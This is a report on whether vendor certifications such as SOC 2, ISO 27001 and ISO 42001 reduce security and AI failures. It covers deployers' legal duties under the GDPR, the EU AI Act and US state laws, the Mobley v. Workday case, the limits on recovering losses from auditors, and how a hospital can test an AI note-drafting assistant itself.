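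Companies often improve their security after an attack, and companies that attract attackers have more reason to invest in it. For both reasons, companies that invest in security can have more breaches on record than those that don't. Schoenfeld's *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits* found that about 29 per cent of S&P 500 companies had a SOC audit, and that managing data for corporate customers helped predict which ones did. A simple count of breaches could therefore make SOC audits appear to increase the risk of a breach, when it was the customers' data that attracted the attackers.

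*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, analyzes 993 Israeli companies' responses to a compulsory government survey that asked about 20 security precautions, such as two-factor login and encryption. Companies with more precautions were more likely to have had to deal with an attack in the previous year.

The study used a 2017 government security directive to separate cause from effect. Companies that said they had fully implemented it had probably adopted their precautions before the attacks in the survey. They had 15.8 precautions on average, against 14.7 at the other companies, and 42 per cent had dealt with an attack, against 49 per cent. Using this difference and controlling for size, industry and internet use, Gandal and colleagues found that precautions reduced attacks. For the riskiest group, large companies that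 used cloud services and sold online, adopting all six basic precautions cut the estimated chance of an attack from 80 to 42 per cent.

That result is probably too optimistic, because the method attributes the whole benefit of following the directive to the listed precautions. Companies that follow a 140-page government document may also have better staff or more attentive managers. The survey also counted failed attacks if the company had to handle them. The reversal is still a strong reason not to rely on raw comparisons, and the result gives some support to certificates that make companies adopt specific precautions.

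Careful companies may also report more of their breaches. S&P Global found that companies with higher security scores were more likely to track and report incidents. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) cites industry estimates that the true number of breaches is 3 to 30 times the number reported. Suppose 4 in 100 certified companies have a breach and half of those report it, while 8 in 100 uncertified companies have a breach and a fifth of those report it. The public record would show 2 breaches per 100 certified companies and 1.6 per 100 uncertified ones, even though certified companies were breached half as often.

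### ISO 27001, SOC 2 and hospital security

*Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, a literature review by Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen (2026), found that research on ISO 27001, the information security standard, has mostly looked at why companies adopt it. A few studies examined share prices, with mixed results. One found no significant effect among 32 American companies, while another found that prices rose after 111 announcements of certification. Share prices reflect what investors believe about a certificate, and those beliefs may be wrong.

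*An Effect Analysis of ISO/IEC 27001 Certification* (Toftegaard, 2023) came closer to measuring security itself. It studied Norwegian electricity grid operators and found that certification had a significant positive effect on small operators' technical security. The result was inconclusive for medium-sized operators and pointed to a negative effect for large ones. This may be because small companies have more basic problems for an audit to uncover.

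An ISO 27001 certificate doesn't guarantee that a company has basic security controls in place, either. Pye Tait Consulting's survey included 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42 per cent of them said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls.

Some evidence offered for ISO 27001 is much weaker. PECB, which sells certification, has pointed out that none of the companies in the largest data breaches of 2014 and 2015 was certified. A thesis by Pandey compares certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches. Data on victims can't show whether certification helps without data on how common it is among similar companies that were not breached. If 2 per cent of comparable companies were certified and certification had no effect, there would be a 45 per cent chance of finding no certified companies among 40 victims (0.98^40).

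Schoenfeld's summary of his SOC research covers who gets the audits and what they cost, but not whether those companies have fewer breaches. A closer parallel to the hospital's problem is research on American hospitals that declared they had met the federal "meaningful use" standards for electronic health records. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, matched these hospitals with similar ones and compared how breaches changed in each group. Comparing changes removes the effect of fixed differences between the groups, such as one always having been a more attractive target.

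Hospitals that made the declaration had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and later fell, while malicious breaches by staff had no link with the declaration. The early rise might mean that hospitals had begun to notice accidents they used to miss, or that staff were struggling with new systems. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), an earlier study of 243 hospitals, found that compliance had no effect on actual security at hospitals with mature security operations. Like the Norwegian result, this suggests that organisations with weak security have the most to gain.

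### What a study of AI certificates would need

All of this research concerns older schemes for privacy or information security. None of it measures whether vendors with ISO 42001 or AIUC-1 certificates have fewer AI failures, and the first three-year ISO 42001 certificates have not yet expired. A hospital that expects a certified vendor's AI to invent fewer drugs is extrapolating from research on firewalls and junk mail.

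Counting serious incidents would be a slow way to find out whether certified vendors fail less often. If 4 per cent of uncertified vendors had a serious incident each year and certification halved that rate, a study would need about 1,140 vendors in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference within a year. There may not be that many vendors of note-drafting assistants worldwide.

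Errors in notes are much more common, so researchers could measure those instead. If 1 per cent of uncertified vendors' notes contained an invented drug and certification halved the rate, about 4,700 notes from each group would be enough in principle to detect the difference. In practice the study would need more, because notes from the same vendor tend to have similar faults. Clinicians would compare the notes with recordings, without knowing which vendors were certified. Since they would check every vendor's notes in the same way, it wouldn't matter which vendors were more candid about their mistakes.

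The researchers would also need each vendor's certification date and scope, and samples of notes from before and after that date. They could then compare the change at certified vendors with the change at similar uncertified ones over the same months, as Kwon and Johnson did. If certified vendors were better to begin with and didn't improve, the certificate would still help a hospital choose between vendors, but it wouldn't have made any of them safer.

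A randomised trial would be more convincing. A hospital association or government could offer to pay for certification for a randomly chosen half of a group of small vendors, then compare all the vendors that received the offer with all those that didn't. Comparing only those that accepted would bring back the selection problem, because the keenest vendors would be most likely to accept.

For security failures, public records could supplement the trial. *sec-certs* (2023) automatically matches products certified under Common Criteria, a scheme for evaluating the security of individual products, with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. Matching AI products in the same way would require certifiers to publish exactly which product and version each certificate covers.

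AIUC could contribute data on its insurance claims. It insures agents it has certified, so the data can't show how uncertified agents would have done. But AIUC could check whether agents that barely passed its tests led to more claims than those that passed easily. If they didn't, the tests probably measure the wrong things.

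## What the deployer remains responsible for and can check

Nobody has yet measured whether certified AI vendors fail less often than others, so a hospital should work out in advance who would be responsible if its vendor failed. The hospital keeps its own legal duties even if the vendor is certified, though under most of the laws that affect the hospital, the certificate helps to show that it chose the vendor with care.

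### Patient data

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, treats the hospital as the "controller" of its patients' data and the vendor as a "processor" acting on its behalf. Under Article 28, the hospital may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of protection. The contract between them must require the vendor to supply evidence of compliance and to allow audits and inspections. The vendor needs the hospital's authorisation to pass data to another processor, such as a model developer, and is liable to the hospital if that processor fails to meet its data protection obligations.

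Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a hospital can use a vendor's certificate to help show that the vendor offers sufficient guarantees, but only if the certificate comes from a scheme approved under Article 42. Europrivacy was approved in 2022. SOC 2 and ISO 42001 are not approved schemes, though a hospital can still keep them on file as ordinary evidence. Under Article 42, even an approved certificate does not reduce the hospital's or the vendor's responsibility. Regulators must take approved certification into account when they set a fine, but only for the company that holds it.

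If the hospital and the vendor are both responsible for a breach, a patient can claim the full loss from either. A hospital that pays can then try to recover the vendor's share.

American hospitals are in a similar position. The US Department of Health and Human Services does not recognise private certifications of compliance with its security rule for health data, and warns that these certifications do not relieve anyone of their legal obligations.

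### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 26 of the AI Act gives duties to deployers of high-risk systems. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, and make sure any input data they control is relevant and representative. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, report serious incidents, and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. A vendor's certificate doesn't fulfil any of these duties, because they concern how the deployer uses the system.

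The Digital Omnibus text published by the Council of the EU applies these duties from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

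An assistant that only drafts notes may not be high-risk. It could become high-risk if the hospital also used it to decide which emergency patients to treat first, which is an Annex III purpose. Changing the purpose in this way could also give the hospital the much heavier duties of a provider.

Under Article 82, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulator that finds a high-risk system dangerous can order the companies responsible to fix it, even if the system is fully compliant. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer of certain decisions made with Annex III systems, so a hospital that rejects a nurse's application on an AI tool's advice can't just refer her to the vendor.

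### What US bank regulators expect

The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the OCC issued joint guidance on third-party risk in June 2023. They told banks that using an outside company does not diminish a bank's responsibility to operate safely and obey the law. Banks may use SOC reports and certificates in their checks, but should consider whether the scope and results are relevant to the service they are buying and whether to look further.

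The guidance is not binding law, and it lets banks do less for low-risk suppliers. If a bank lacks the bargaining power to get the terms it wants, the guidance advises it to work out what risk that leaves, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and consider negotiating jointly with other banks. Hospitals could do the same.

### State laws that reward a recognised framework

A few American states offer legal protection to companies that follow a recognised security framework. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company sued over a data breach has a defence to some claims if its own security programme reasonably conforms to a listed framework, such as the ISO 27000 family of standards.

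Texas extends a narrower version to AI in its *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026. A defendant is not liable for a violation that it discovers through internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. A hospital could argue that ISO 42001 qualifies, but it would have to comply with the standard itself and couldn't rely on its vendor's certificate. The Act also protects a defendant that discovers the violation by testing, whether or not it follows a framework.

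The protection is worth less than it sounds because only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and most of its bans concern intentional harm, such as deploying AI to discriminate. If an AI system invented a drug in a note, that would not normally violate the Act.

Colorado, by contrast, replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before it took effect. The old law would have given some companies a defence if they followed NIST's AI framework or ISO 42001. The new one drops that defence, according to the vendor GLACIS (2026), and the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It is due to start on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)).

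Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending decisions. Vendors must tell deployers about a tool's known limitations and notify them of material updates, including changes to model parameters and default settings, "within a reasonable time". If a decision breaks the state's discrimination laws, a court divides fault between vendor and deployer. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other, though either can insure against it. Complying with the new law is not a defence to claims under other laws.

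Most of these duties do not apply to healthcare providers and their vendors, except in employment decisions. A vendor would therefore have to tell a Colorado hospital about a change to the hospital's recruitment software, but would have to tell it about a change to its note-drafting assistant only if their contract required it.

Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have not been able to defend against a discrimination claim by saying that they used AI. The state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing but does not have to, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

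### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known test of who is responsible for an AI tool bought from a vendor is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley alleges that employers using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and that its AI features discriminate by race, age and disability.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it, according to Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*. That July she rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not adequately alleged that it recruited candidates for employers. But she let him argue that Workday was the employers' agent, because he had plausibly alleged that they had given it the job of rejecting candidates. One rejection had arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an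 hour after he applied.

Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) explains one of the judge's reasons. If a vendor secretly built a tool to screen out graduates of historically black colleges, the employers using it would not know. She reasoned that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the law could treat the vendor as an agent.

In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective age discrimination claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 she let claims under California law continue because the company has its headquarters there.

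On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up the age collective and to refuse wider class claims that could cover millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

- Each customer switches the features on and configures them, and its recruiters decide whom to reject.
- There is no evidence that the AI features scored or screened most of the 15,000.
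- Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument is weaker than it looks because almost every employer rejects most applicants, so finding rejections in both groups is little evidence either way. A useful comparison would show whether older applicants did worse, relative to younger ones, where the features were on than where they were off. The plaintiffs don't have that comparison either, since Workday says the data they obtained contains no ages. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that the software discriminated.

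In 2025, Workday announced ISO 42001 certification and an outside assessment against NIST's AI framework. Bot Mutiny reports no arguments that rely on either. They would be weak evidence on the main question because ISO 42001 sets no limit on how differently a tool may treat older and younger applicants.

Employers could face liability whichever side wins the case. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", which implies that its customers made them. If the court agrees, rejected applicants have more reason to sue those customers. If it finds that Workday was the employers' agent, the employers may still be liable, because an employer is generally legally responsible for what its agent does on its behalf.

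The court has not decided whether an employer could recover its losses from Workday, or whether relying on Workday's certificates would count in the employer's favour. Mills notes that a 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give less priority to cases that allege unequal results without proof of intent to discriminate, but applicants can still sue.

### Why a hospital can seldom recover from the auditor

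A hospital that suffers a loss after an auditor wrongly passes its vendor might want to sue the auditor, especially if the vendor is a start-up with little money. Without a contract with the auditor, the hospital would have to show that the auditor owed it a duty of care.

The first obstacle to getting compensation for a wrong SOC 2 report is the report's restricted-use wording. Even where that wording names the vendor's customers as permitted readers, it doesn't by itself entitle them to compensation.

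Courts have also been reluctant to let outsiders sue accountants for carelessness. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (New York, 1931), Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". New York still requires a relationship close to a contract, including conduct by the accountant that shows a link to the particular reader. Many other states allow claims from a limited group that the accountant knew would receive and rely on the work. A vendor's existing customer has a better chance in those states, particularly if the report lists customers as intended readers.

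These limits protect auditors against claims of carelessness but not of fraud. If an auditor signed results for tests it knew nobody had run, a reader who relied on them could sue.

The vendor's contract with the auditor often caps the auditor's liability, sometimes at the fee. If the fee was $20,000 and a breach cost the vendor $2 million, the vendor could then recover at most 1 per cent of its loss from the auditor.

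The hospital would also have to prove that it relied on the report and that an accurate one would have changed its decision. If its staff filed the report without opening it, the claim would probably fail on reliance. Many hospitals would have signed even with an accurate report, because they wanted the product. The banks that sued Target's assessor, Trustwave, withdrew within a week, so their case didn't test any of these points.

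Certifiers sometimes have to pay damages. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that national law determines whether such a certifier is liable to patients, and in 2021, more than ten years after the fraud was discovered, a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. That certification was part of a legal approval process for medical devices, so a claimant relying on a voluntary ISO 42001 certificate would have a weaker legal basis.

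The AI Act requires the bodies that carry out its official outside assessments to have liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability. This makes a successful claim more likely to be paid, but most Annex III systems don't need an outside assessment.

### What contracts and insurance can shift

Some lawyers would say that the hospital doesn't need to sue the auditor, because it can make the vendor pay by contract and insure the rest. For financial losses, this is largely right. A vendor can agree to cover patients' claims and the costs of notifying patients and of an investigation. A certificate can also help if an insurer charges less because the hospital chooses certified vendors.

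The deployer needs to check the liability limits, because many software contracts cap the vendor's liability at one year's fees. Under such a cap, a hospital that pays $25,000 a year could recover at most 1.25 per cent of a $2 million loss from the vendor. Customers often negotiate a separate cap for data breaches. If the loss came from a breach, a $1 million cap would cover half of it.

The vendor must also be able to pay. If a single breach affects 200 customers equally, a vendor's $5 million insurance policy provides only $25,000 for each. The hospital doesn't have to share its own policy with the vendor's other customers, but that policy may exclude regulatory fines or harm caused by a wrong medical record, so the hospital should ask its insurer specifically about the assistant.

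Insurance can't make stolen records private again or undo the harm from a wrong drug. The hospital therefore still needs to check the assistant.

### What half a day of reading can settle

The cheapest checks use documents that the hospital has already received or can get by asking. Somebody who knows what to look for could do all of these in about half a day:

| Check | Where to look | Reason to ask more |
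|---|---|---|
| Scope | System description, or the certificate's scope statement | The assistant's name is missing |
| Dates | The auditor's opinion | The period ended many months ago and there is no bridge letter |
| Exceptions | Table of tests and results | A failed control protects recordings or governs software changes |
| Assumed controls | List of controls left to customers and suppliers | Nobody at the hospital is responsible for one of them |
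| Auditor's licence | State accountancy board's website. For a certifier, the accreditation body's register. | No current licence, or an accreditation that doesn't cover ISO 42001 |
| Peer review | The accounting firm's latest peer review report, on request | Any result other than "pass", or no review yet |

The assumed controls are the most urgent to check, because the hospital may already be failing to perform one. The last two checks can expose an unlicensed or failing firm, but a firm can pass both and still do poor work for one client.

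The hospital should also ask which company hosts the assistant's model and what the model's exact version name is, not just its brand. A vendor that can't name the version probably can't say what it tested. If the vendor records the model version and the instructions it gave the model with every note, the hospital can later find all the notes that a faulty version wrote.

### The hospital's own tests

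A hospital learns most about the assistant by testing it on the hospital's own consultations, which requires only the patients' permission. The test should include the cases most likely to cause trouble, such as consultations that involve interpreters, noisy wards or drugs with similar names. The hospital should withhold the recordings from the vendor so that the vendor can't tune the product to them.

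If clinicians check 300 notes and find no invented drugs, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate for consultations like these is below 1 per cent. At ten minutes a note, that takes 50 hours. A small clinic that checks 60 notes in 10 hours and also finds none can conclude only that the rate is below about 5 per cent. The smaller check can't prove the assistant safe, but it would reveal a fault that affects one note in ten.

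The recordings become more useful when the model changes, because the hospital can run them again. Suppose the old version invented a drug in 3 of the 300 notes and the new version does so in 12 others. If the versions were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3.5 per cent of the time. The hospital would have good grounds to complain to the vendor and to stop using the new version until it had an answer.

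The hospital can also test its doctors. Most vendors rely on a doctor to approve each note, but tired doctors approve notes without reading them. In a training exercise, the hospital could put a wrong drug into 20 practice drafts and count how many of the errors the doctors catch. If they miss half, the vendor's main safeguard is much weaker than its documents suggest.

### Terms that need bargaining power

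Some protections depend on what the vendor will agree to. The most valuable is notice of model changes, ideally 30 days in advance with the option to stay on the old version while the hospital repeats its tests. A vendor can't promise to keep offering a model after the developer retires it, but it can usually pass on the developer's warning that the model will be retired.

The contract's terms for reporting incidents matter almost as much. Under GDPR, a hospital generally has 72 hours after learning of a data breach to tell the regulator, and the vendor must inform the hospital without undue delay. American health privacy rules give the vendor up to 60 days to inform the hospital, but a contract can shorten that to a day or two. Standard clauses often define an incident as a loss of data, so the contract should also cover errors in the assistant's notes. If another hospital reports that the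 assistant is confusing two drugs, the vendor should have to tell every customer.

Article 28 of GDPR gives European hospitals the right to audit their vendors, but vendors often offer a SOC 2 report instead. A small hospital is unlikely to negotiate an annual audit visit. It has a better chance of securing the right to investigate after a serious incident or to see the vendor's test results for each new version.

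### What a small hospital cannot check

A small hospital can't inspect the model developer's training or security, test the cloud host's controls or read the auditor's working papers. It also can't rule out that a vendor has deceived both its auditor and its customers. A national health service or a large group of hospitals could get some of this access.

A hospital acting alone can reduce how much it has to take on trust. It can block the assistant from sending messages or ordering tests, and keep it out of departments where errors would be hardest to spot. If the vendor won't promise to give notice of model changes, the hospital can rerun 60 of its recordings every month and look for changes itself.
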